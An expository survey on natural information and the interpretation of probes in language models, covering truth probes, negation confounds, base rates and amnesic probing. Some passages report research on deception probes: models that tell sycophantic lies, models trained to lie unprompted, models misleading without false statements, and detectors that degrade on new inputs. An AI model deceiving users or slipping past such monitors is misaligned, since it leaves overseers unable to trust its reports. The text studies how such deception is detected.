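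Philosophers disagree about whether the change in probability is the whole content of a signal. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, identifies the content with a list of log ratios that measure this change, one for each possible event. On this view, smoke would not mean fire in a world with constant fire and occasional smoke, because it would not make fire more probable. Scarantino adds the events' probabilities given the signal to the list, because a receiver also wants to know what the world is probably like.

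Experiments on animal learning support the emphasis on changes in probability. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, describes Robert Rescorla's work with rats that heard a tone and received electric shocks. When the probability of a shock was 0.4 with the tone and 0 without it, the rats formed the strongest possible association between tone and shock. When it was 0.2 with the tone and 0 without it, the association was nearly as strong. But when it was 0.2 in both cases, the rats hardly learned any association. The shock followed the tone equally often in the last two experiments, so the rats' learning depended on whether the tone made a shock more likely.

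The account also allows accidental correlations to carry information, which Dretske ruled out. Suppose all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. For someone whose background data include this fact, learning that a coin is in the pocket carries the information that it is silver. Scarantino defends this by distinguishing what information is from when a signal transmits it reliably. The correlation is unreliable because we cannot use it to infer whether a coin that Goodman might put there tomorrow would be silver.

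### The reference class

If probabilities are frequencies, we have to decide which cases to count. Ruth Millikan raised this problem against accounts based on correlation, including an earlier one of her own. According to Stegmann, she had held that natural signs are instances of types that correlate with what they signify. On that account, there must be a reason why the correlation extends over time or from one place to another, so it can be imperfect and local, but not accidental.

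Millikan's example is a kind of bacterium that swims along the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes it down to the less oxygenated water it needs. In the southern hemisphere, the same direction takes it up to water with more oxygen. An individual bacterium belongs to the class of bacteria in the north, that of bacteria in all the oceans, and any number of arbitrary classes. The probability that there is less oxygen to the north depends on which class is used.

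Millikan later proposed that the relevant class is the cases the animal or its species has sampled. Scarantino welcomes the proposal but treats it as a special case of information being relative to background data, which can include much besides sampled frequencies. Millikan's proposal makes information relative to a user. For a moderator, the relevant cases would be the messages that reach their queue, which may be quite unlike the probe's test set.

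Millikan also stopped requiring a correlation, because some signs appear only once. If Suzy's mitten is lying on the path to the side door, it is a sign that she is home from school, even if she has never dropped a mitten there before. Millikan explains such cases by the *non-accidental recurrence* of a pattern, which can be so detailed that even a single repetition is unlikely to occur by chance. Scarantino replies that the mitten and Suzy's being home are correlated if we interpret probability as the degree of belief that the evidence justifies. The mitten makes it more reasonable to believe that she is home, regardless of how often this has happened before.

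### Whether false information is information

In Scarantino's reconstruction, Millikan's later account has two conditions:

r's being G carries natural information about s's being F if and only if a non-accidental pattern relates the two, and s is F.

The second condition makes information *factive*, so a signal can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Dretske, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, defends the same requirement by comparing false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. If the clerk at an information booth sends you in the wrong direction, you can legitimately complain, and the clerk can't reply that you never asked for *true* information. Truth alone is not enough, though, because you can't learn the time from a stopped clock even when it shows the right time.

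Scarantino holds that an eagle alarm call carries information about eagles even when no eagle is present. On his view, the call carries the true information that an eagle has become more probable, not the false information that one is present, because it carries only probabilistic information. So the dispute is partly about what content to attribute to the signal.

Scarantino also argues that factivity can lead to odd results. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of measles and the same probability of flu, and a fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99 but that of flu only to 0.1001. If the patient turns out to have flu, then on Millikan's account the fever was a sign of flu and not of measles, although nobody could have learned this from the fever. In another example, a rat freezes when it hears a bell that almost always precedes a shock. It freezes whether or not the shock comes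 this time, so the probabilities explain its behaviour better than the outcome does.

Against this trend, Baker (2021), in *Natural Information, Factivity and Nomicity*, defends an account on which information is both lawful and true. Baker argues that Dretske's theory is too strict because of the laws it requires, and that critics have confused this problem with a separate one about truth. Dropping the truth requirement would leave the laws as strict as before. For example, every correct positive reading from the toxicity probe qualifies as information if we require only that the reading raises the probability of toxicity and that the message really is toxic, but none qualifies if we require a law without exceptions.

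Baker still keeps the laws, but accepts that natural information cannot do everything philosophers have wanted from it. In particular, it isn't enough to determine the cognitive or biological content of a process, and a theory of natural information alone can't settle which reference class to use. This makes the strictness less damaging, but some other theory is needed to explain the rat's response to a false alarm.

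### One probe at two base rates

The *base rate*, the share of messages that are toxic, affects how far a positive reading from the toxicity probe can be trusted, as it did with the plural sentences in the last section. In a test set where half the messages are toxic, 95% of positive readings are right. If a website receives 10,000 messages, of which only 100 are toxic, the probe catches 95 of these but also gives positive readings to 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of its 590 positive readings, or about 16%, are right.

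| | Toxic messages are 50% | Toxic messages are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Overall support from a positive reading | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Increase in probability | 1.9 times | 16 times |
| Incremental information from a positive reading | 0.93 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Mutual information, averaged over all readings | 0.71 bits | 0.04 bits |

A positive reading carries more than four times as much incremental information about toxicity on the website as in the test set, yet it is much more likely to be wrong. A reading can at most double the probability of toxicity when half the messages are toxic, but when toxicity is rare, the probability can rise sixteenfold and still be low. Mutual information is lower on the website because positive readings are uncommon there and a negative reading mostly confirms that a message is not toxic, which was already very likely.

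The base rate does not affect the verdict on most of the accounts:

| Account | Positive reading, toxic message | Positive reading, harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 | no information that it is toxic | none |
| Law without exceptions | no information that it is toxic | none |
| Counterfactual | information, if a harmless version would have tested negative | none |
| Changed probability | information about its being toxic | information about its being toxic |
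| Non-accidental recurrence, plus truth | information, if the correlation has a reason | none |

On the changed-probability account, the reading is informative in both settings, though the base rate determines how much information it carries and how strongly it supports the conclusion. Millikan's earlier account also requires the correlation to have been strong enough to influence how animals use the sign. A correlation of 16% might be strong enough, since a moderator who reads only the 590 flagged messages instead of all 10,000 will still find 95 of the 100 toxic ones.

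Kraemer (2015), in *Natural probabilistic information*, suggests that only a sequence of natural signs carries probabilistic information. On Dretske's theory, a single positive reading could carry the information that a message is toxic with a probability of 0.16 only if the reading made it certain that the probability was 0.16. This would require second-order objective probabilities, which Kraemer finds implausible. A long run of positive readings, however, might carry information about roughly how many of the flagged messages are toxic.

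Accuracy alone can't tell a reader which of these situations a probe is in. The probe is 95% accurate in both, and on the website it is less accurate than a rule that calls every message harmless, which would be right 99% of the time. A researcher who tests a probe on equal numbers of positive and negative examples should therefore report its sensitivity and specificity separately, together with the base rate. Readers can then work out the overall support for a base rate of their own:

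odds after a positive reading = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For this probe, a positive reading multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, while odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. For its positive readings to be right 95% of the time on the website, the probe would need to keep its sensitivity and give positive readings to only about 0.05% of harmless messages, instead of 5%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but they may differ because the harmless messages on a real website may include jokes, quotations and slang that were missing from the test set.

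### What the accounts agree on

On all of these accounts, a prediction can be right without carrying information. The earlier probe that always predicts "singular" is right 95% of the time when 95% of subjects are singular, but its output is no more informative about the subject's number than the stopped clock is about the time.

The accounts also treat information as objective once certain things are fixed, but they disagree about which things. Dretske's first definition requires fixing the receiver's knowledge and the channel conditions, Scarantino's requires fixing the background data, and Millikan's requires fixing the cases that a user has sampled. A probe's positive reading can therefore carry different amounts of information in two settings, even though the amount in each is objective.

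The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* holds that one part of our environment can carry information about another only if the environment behaves in a reliable, non-random way. Scarantino's account fits this description least well, because it allows information to rest on an accidental correlation. But Scarantino agrees that we can't count on accidental correlations to hold in future or counterfactual cases, and suspects that only reliable information can give rise to representation. Whichever account of information is right, a researcher who wants to trust a probe on new inputs therefore has to find out why its readings correlate with the concept.

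## Where a probe's correlation falls short of a lawlike relation

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on 1,000 statements about cities. Of the 500 true statements, 490 are affirmative, like "The city of Paris is in France", and 10 contain "not". Of the 500 false ones, 490 contain "not", like "The city of Paris is not in France", and 10 are affirmative. A probe that detects only the word "not", and labels statements false if they contain it and true otherwise, classifies 98% of the set correctly. It will do just as well on held-out statements from the same source.

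The same probe does much worse on other sets:

| Test set | True statements without "not" | False statements without "not" | Accuracy | Information about truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training set | 98% | 2% | 98% | 0.86 bits |
| Truth and negation unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Relation reversed | 2% | 98% | 2% | 0.86 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the probe's answer and the truth. It is as high in the reversed set as in the training set, because someone who knew about the reversal could flip every answer and be right just as often.

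Training can favour the confound over the concept. Suppose the activations also contain a noisier signal that correctly indicates whether a statement is true 95% of the time, however the statement is worded. A probe that could use only one of the two signals would do better on the training set by detecting "not", which gives the right answer for 98% of the statements. It would get all 20 statements in which truth and negation disagree wrong, while a probe that read the noisier signal would get about 19 of them right. But these statements make up only 2% of the set, so they hardly affect average accuracy. A researcher who suspects a confound should score them separately.

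*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes on the middle-layer activations of language models could also tell negated sentences from affirmative ones perfectly.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether truth probes work on negated statements. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear rule, and trained it on activations from late layers of Meta's language model LLaMA 30b. The statements covered seven topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts, and few contained negations. When they trained the probe on six topics and tested it on the seventh, its accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

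They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers.

| Test statements | Training on affirmative statements from other topics | Wider training |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
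| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The wider training included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic, but the probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some other property that correlates with truth in the training data. One property they suggest is "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected this property would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. The absence of negation alone can't have been what the probes learned, because nearly all the training statements, both true and false, were affirmative. Another possibility is that the probe detected whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbits" and "sun" do. If it ignored the negation, a probe with 82% accuracy on affirmative facts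 would score about 18% on negated ones. The actual scores for negated facts fall between these two figures, so neither explanation fits by itself.

The confound from the worked case did appear in a second experiment, on contrast-consistent search. This method uses pairs made of a statement and its negation to train a probe, without labels, to score one near 1 and the other near 0. A probe could do this by detecting truth or by detecting the word "not". At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated statements 0.04, but it classified statements correctly as true or false only 55% of the time.

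*Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed an explanation for the failure on negated statements. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is an average activation, t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a second direction whose meaning depends on negation. The product τp is the same for "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated). So t_P marks whether the claim would be true without the "not".

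A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions, and its w points along t_G + t_P. If the directions are perpendicular, its score for a centred activation is

w·h = τ(|t_G|² + p|t_P|²)

For a negated statement, p is −1, so the score is τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²). On these statements, the probe works if t_G is longer than t_P, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer. Researchers can separate the two directions by training on both affirmative and negated statements. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

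Poulis and colleagues tracked the two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. As the formula implies, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. The two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, the layer that *Truth is Universal* had analysed. In the middle layers, t_G was the stronger direction and the probes transferred well.

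Poulis and colleagues suggest that probes on early layers may capture surface features instead of truth. That seems too dismissive, since a network can link Paris to France only if it has stored some geography. But the early activations do not reflect the effect of the word "not".

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found lies in the language model rather than in the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a probe only slightly better than chance would pass. But *Social Priors* (2026) reports a much stronger result for Qwen3-32B, in which a single truth direction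 had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and among negated ones. For simple statements in large recent models, negation is no longer a good reason to doubt truth probes, provided the researcher chooses a suitable layer and trains on both kinds of statement.

### Other topics, tasks and kinds of lie

A probe that works on negated statements may still fail on other kinds. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the probe trained on shorter lists mostly failed to detect it.

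How well probes transfer to new datasets also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for correctness on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. In a Llama model, the probes outperformed a baseline that always guesses the more common label, by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and 15.2 on the others. In Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse on average than that baseline. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a truth direction transferred well between writing styles and between medical specialties, but less consistently between collections of text.

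Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

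Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on each of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist even where a probe trained on one domain fails on another. Their result shows that failed transfer is weak evidence against a general direction, but a direction that works in every training domain need not correspond to anything the domains share. Suppose one entry of h marks truth in statements about cities and is 0 for other statements, while a second entry does the same for sycophantic answers. A probe that adds the two entries works perfectly in both domains, although the network has two separate signals. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be sums of specific ones.

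Probes for lying have an additional confound. In the main dataset of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Every lie in the training data therefore follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe might detect the instruction instead of the lie. To address this, the audit design also includes scoring the probes on other kinds of lie.

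*Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 models to lie without being instructed to, and found that every detector that used activations did much worse on them than on models prompted to lie. We would expect this if the detectors were responding partly to the instruction to lie, although the extra training may also have changed how the models encode lying.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without making false statements. If every deceptive reply in a dataset is false, the dataset can't be used to determine whether a probe tracks truth or honesty.

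### Trained nouns and new nouns

A relation between activations and a concept can hold for a good reason and still be much narrower than a probe's score suggests. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small transformers on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" names a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Each of 32 nouns kept one shape word across sentences, while its colour and texture words varied. Children who learn enough nouns for objects of a particular shape come to expect new nouns to pick out objects by shape too. Cacioli tested whether transformers would learn this general rule.

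At layer 6 of the largest models, a linear probe identified the correct shape word for a trained noun, out of ten options, with 99.2% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 11.5%, close to chance. But when the models had to choose between two shape words for a new noun, they were right only 50–52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the test sentence gave no clue to the new noun's shape, so even a learner that knew every noun has a fixed shape could only have guessed. In a more informative follow-up test, Cacioli first showed the models an example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about "zull". The average rank of the right shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But when Cacioli asked about a different new noun after the same example, the rank was 4.33. The improvement apparently came from the form of the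 example sentence, not from learning that a zull is sallo.

Cacioli's scrambled control shows that the 99.2% is weak evidence that the network learned the general rule. In the scrambled texts, each noun still had one constant feature, but the kind of feature varied at random from noun to noun, so there was no general rule about shape to learn. A probe on models trained on these texts still reached about 87%. A probe can therefore score very well when the network has only stored facts about individual nouns. The additional 12 points suggest that the consistent texts made the shape words easier to decode, but this is far from showing that the network learned the rule.

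A more basic problem with the new nouns was that their activations were nearly identical, because training had never adjusted their input vectors. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the input vectors of trained ones, the difference disappeared.

For the trained nouns, the relation between activation and shape word is not accidental, because training stored the pairings in the weights, where they remain each time someone runs the network on "blicket". In situation theory's terms, the relation is a constraint that holds under the background condition that the noun is one of the 32. Cacioli's probe was trained and tested only on those nouns, so its accuracy could not show that the relation depends on this condition.

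### Tests for a lawlike relation

No finite experiment can prove that a relation is lawlike, but a researcher can rule out particular ways it might be accidental or narrow.

**Holding the confound fixed.** In the worked case, the researcher can score affirmative and negated statements separately, as *Social Priors* did. A probe that detects only "not" gives the same output for every statement within each group, so its AUROC there is 0.5. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applied this idea to moral judgements. A probe might classify an action as wrong just because its description contains "betray", so both sentences in each pair used the same morally loaded verb and differed only in context. The probe still scored 0.85 on types of sentence it had not seen in training. Passing this test shows that the probe doesn't depend on the confound held fixed, but it doesn't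 rule out confounds nobody has thought of, such as other words in the context that tend to go with wrongdoing.

A **minimal pair** changes the concept and as little else as possible. Changing "The city of Paris is in France" to "The city of Paris is in Japan" makes the statement false, but the probe might just associate "Japan" with falsehood. Adding "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Tokyo is in France" solves this, because each city and country now appears in one true and one false statement. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether a model's activations reflect the future consequences of a choice. In one version of a task, the first of two states leads to a reward and the second is a dead end. The other version reverses these roles but keeps the labels the same, so a probe can be right about both versions only if its answer changes with the roles.

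Passing a test with minimal pairs supports the counterfactual claim that the probe's reading would have been different if the statement had been false. Minimal pairs can also reveal information that an ordinary probe misses. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) probed language models for a digit in a question. The activations also varied widely between questions for other reasons, so the study took ten variants of each question and subtracted their average activation, which removed what the variants had in common. On question templates that the probe had not seen, average accuracy was 79–88% in three models, compared with 12–27% for a standard probe. The method needs all ten variants, so it can show that the digit is present but can't read it from a single new question.

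A researcher can test whether the relation depends on background conditions by changing something that should make no difference to the concept, such as spelling, style or prompt. If the original probe still works, the relation does not depend on that condition. If it fails, the researcher should train a new probe on the changed inputs to help find out why.

The activations may still contain the information in a form that the original probe can't detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe on three new datasets, where its AUROC was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that narrow training data caused a similar failure. Probes on Gemma 3 models had an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but were fragile when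 the inputs changed. After training on a variety of styles, they averaged about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data.

Alternatively, the activations themselves may separate the concept less well. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, negated them, reordered their words or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in accuracy could not be due to using a direction fitted to the original wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for simple statements in their original form, and it fell as the wording became less like the text that models train on. Non-linear probes declined as well. The pattern held across four model families, even for questions that the model had answered correctly. Choosing a better direction may therefore not fully restore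 a probe's accuracy on unusual wording.

The prompt and the network's weights are background conditions too. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A probe that passes every test on one version of a model therefore needs new tests after the model is trained further.

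**Unseen domains.** Confounds are often specific to one kind of data, so a probe that relies on one tends to fail elsewhere. Kutluozen and colleagues add that high accuracy is compatible with either a linear world model or a much larger curved structure, and that the difference matters for unfamiliar inputs. But a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" did transfer to another domain. At layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated statements and ones that combined two claims. Few properties of numbers could help with geography, so the probe must have detected something that true equations and true statements about cities share.

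That shared property could be something other than truth, such as the network assigning a higher probability to the last word of a true statement. The negated statements count against this explanation, because naming the city's actual country makes a negated statement false. Testing on more varied domains leaves fewer such alternatives. But the same probe did much worse on equations with two operations, so the property shared by arithmetic and geography did not extend to slightly harder arithmetic.

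### Correlates and early vision

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies to Levinstein and Herrmann that probes are still useful when they read a correlate of the concept. If activations are correlated with Y, and Y with truth, the activations may still reduce uncertainty about truth indirectly. Yetman compares this with V1, an early visual area. Its neurons respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their firing as information about objects. Yetman also argues that how well any shortcut works depends on the environment. For instance, BERT treated a sentence as following from another if it was made of the same words, which worked on common datasets but failed on others.

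Yetman is right that a probe's result isn't worthless just because the probe detects a correlate of the concept. If information means mutual information, as it does for Yetman, the probe that detects "not" provides 0.86 bits about truth in the training set. But it provides 0 bits in the set where truth and negation are unrelated, so the 0.86 bits depend on the training set as much as on the network.

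The comparison with vision works only for some correlates. The firing of V1 neurons indicates a pattern on the retina because of how the eye and brain are connected, and the pattern indicates an object because of how objects reflect light. Both links hold for a reason, so by the Xerox principle the firing can indicate the object, at least in normal viewing conditions. In the worked case, the first link is just as good, since the activations reliably indicate whether a statement contains "not". But the second link, from "not" to falsehood, exists only because of how the researcher chose the statements, since nothing about English or geography makes negated statements false.

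The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B are more like V1. Their activations show whether the city and country belong together, and in an affirmative statement of the form "The city of X is in Y", the rules of English make the statement true exactly when they do. So the second link holds for a reason, under the background condition that the statement contains no "not". The comparison is incomplete because Yetman's point also concerns how the brain processes the firing, and a probe can't show whether later layers process these activations as information about truth.

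Yetman adds that if every probe fails, we have strong though defeasible evidence that the activations carry no information about the concept or its correlates. How strong that evidence is depends on how good the probes are. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, standard probes mostly failed to find a digit that minimal pairs showed was present.

We can therefore distinguish two claims that a successful probe might support:

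- The activations encode Z. When Z and its correlates come apart, the reading follows Z.
- The activations encode Y, which tracks Z under certain conditions. When Y and Z come apart, the reading follows Y, but there is a reason why the two go together as long as those conditions hold.

For truth and negation, the first claim fits the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the second fits its early layers. Neither fits the worked case, where the activations encode negation, which correlates with truth only because of how the statements were chosen. A practical application may need only the second claim. Someone could use an early layer to check affirmative statements about cities, provided they can recognise and exclude statements with "not".

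The first claim is relative to the correlates that researchers have separated from Z. Common belief is one of the hardest correlates to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and people already agree on most of these. One of the datasets they used included the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If such claims are labeled "true", a probe for common belief can outscore a probe for truth. To tell the two apart, researchers need statements that many people get wrong but whose truth the network could have learned from its training text. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets that Haller and colleagues used, contains questions about common misconceptions that could serve this purpose.

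## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

A probe for grammatical number can pass every test in the last section, working on new words and new kinds of sentence with no confound to explain its success, even if later layers don't use the information it finds. In the simplest case, a later layer depends on the activation h only through one weighted sum, r·h. If the probe's direction w is perpendicular to r, moving h along w changes the probe's score but doesn't affect that layer.

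A network can easily carry information that it does not use. Each transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a property already present in the word vectors can pass through the network even if no layer responds to it.

Many philosophers say that activations represent a concept only if the network also uses the information. Harding holds that a claim about representation should support an explanation of the form "if the system hadn't represented Z, it would have failed at the task", and that unused information can't explain a success. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of principle in theories of mental content: *information* principles, on which a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, and *use* principles, on which what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour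 it leads to. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use principles often leave it unclear exactly what a state represents. Theories therefore increasingly combine the two.

Neuroscientists and philosophers had the same dispute about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They object that the classifier may use information that the brain doesn't. A decoder's weights can also mislead. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus electrical hum, and a second records only the hum. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives a large weight to a sensor that carries no signal. In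 *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace this point to a 2014 neuroimaging paper and note that neuroimaging researchers could not test the weights by intervening. Researchers can run this test on an artificial network by editing an activation during processing and observing what happens to the output.

### Properties that the task made useless

In an early experiment, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether probes could find properties that a network did not need for its task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One training set contained only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense (69,652 of 392,702), so tense could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large samples with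 mixed tenses. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singulars.

The table gives probe accuracy for one of their recurrent networks. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Fixed in training | Varied, random word vectors | Fixed, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
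| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Fixing the property made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Much of the information came from word vectors produced by an earlier training task. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, and it was still about the same whether or not the property had varied.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. Although the "c" was irrelevant to the task, a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe's accuracy was lower for smaller networks, which had less capacity for irrelevant information.

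In the sentence experiment, the automatic rules for sorting sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 88–89% of the time, so some other tenses and plurals probably got into the "fixed" sets. Still, a property's usefulness in training clearly had little effect on how well a probe could read it. This doesn't show that the finished networks ignored tense, which can only be tested by changing the activations.

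### Removing a concept by projection

One way to test for use is to remove the concept and see whether the network gets worse. Take a toy network whose activations have two entries, and a probe for plural subjects with w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = 0. Since w has length 1, the score w·h measures how far h lies along the probe's direction. Subtracting that part of h removes it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

| Subject | h | w·h | h′ |
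|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (3, 1) | 3 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| singular | (−1, −2) | −2 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| singular | (1, −3) | −1 | (1.8, −2.4) |

Every h′ lies on the line perpendicular to w and has a score of 0, so the original probe can no longer distinguish the sentences. The first two now have identical activations, so no probe can distinguish them. But the third activation is three times as far from the origin. If singular sentences generally have activations further from the origin than plural ones, a new probe trained on the projected activations can still predict number to some extent.

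Researchers therefore repeat the procedure, training a new probe and removing its direction each time, until new linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common label. This method is called iterative null-space projection. In the toy network, a second round would turn every activation into (0, 0), erasing all other information as well. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, so more of that information can survive.

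The last step is to pass h′ on to the rest of the network. If the next layer computes 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, its output for the plural sentence is 1 both before and after the projection, because its weights are perpendicular to w. This layer doesn't use the information along w. A layer that reads only the first entry outputs 3 for the plural sentence and −1 for the first singular one before the projection, and 0.6 for both after it. If positive numbers produce "are" and negative ones produce "is", the projection changes the verb for the singular sentence from "is" to "are".

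### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method on BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed one property at a time from the activations entering BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of directions chosen at random. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, because in this version of the experiment its input included the word.

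| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
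| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words but doesn't use the phrase boundaries, even though a probe can read them roughly as well as many other properties.

The evidence that BERT uses a property is stronger for some properties than for others. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. For grammatical relations, the method removed nearly the whole activation, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the network and retrained the output layer. This restored accuracy to above 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so removing grammatical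 relations had destroyed other information too. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, which by their own criterion is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

The result for phrase boundaries also needs qualifying. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have done the processing that requires phrase boundaries. A network can therefore not use information at one layer even though it has used it at another.

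An experiment on six properties found no significant correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much removing that property hurts the model's performance. With so few properties, it could easily have missed one. Belinkov cites a 2021 study that did find a connection. The more compactly a property's labels could be described given the activations, the more the model's predictions agreed with the property.

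Later methods do less unintended damage. One of them, mean projection, removes only the directions that separate the average activations of the different classes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with the older method, iterative projection, on three properties. Removing random directions hurt the model more than iterative projection did in two of the three cases, but never more than mean projection did.

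### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

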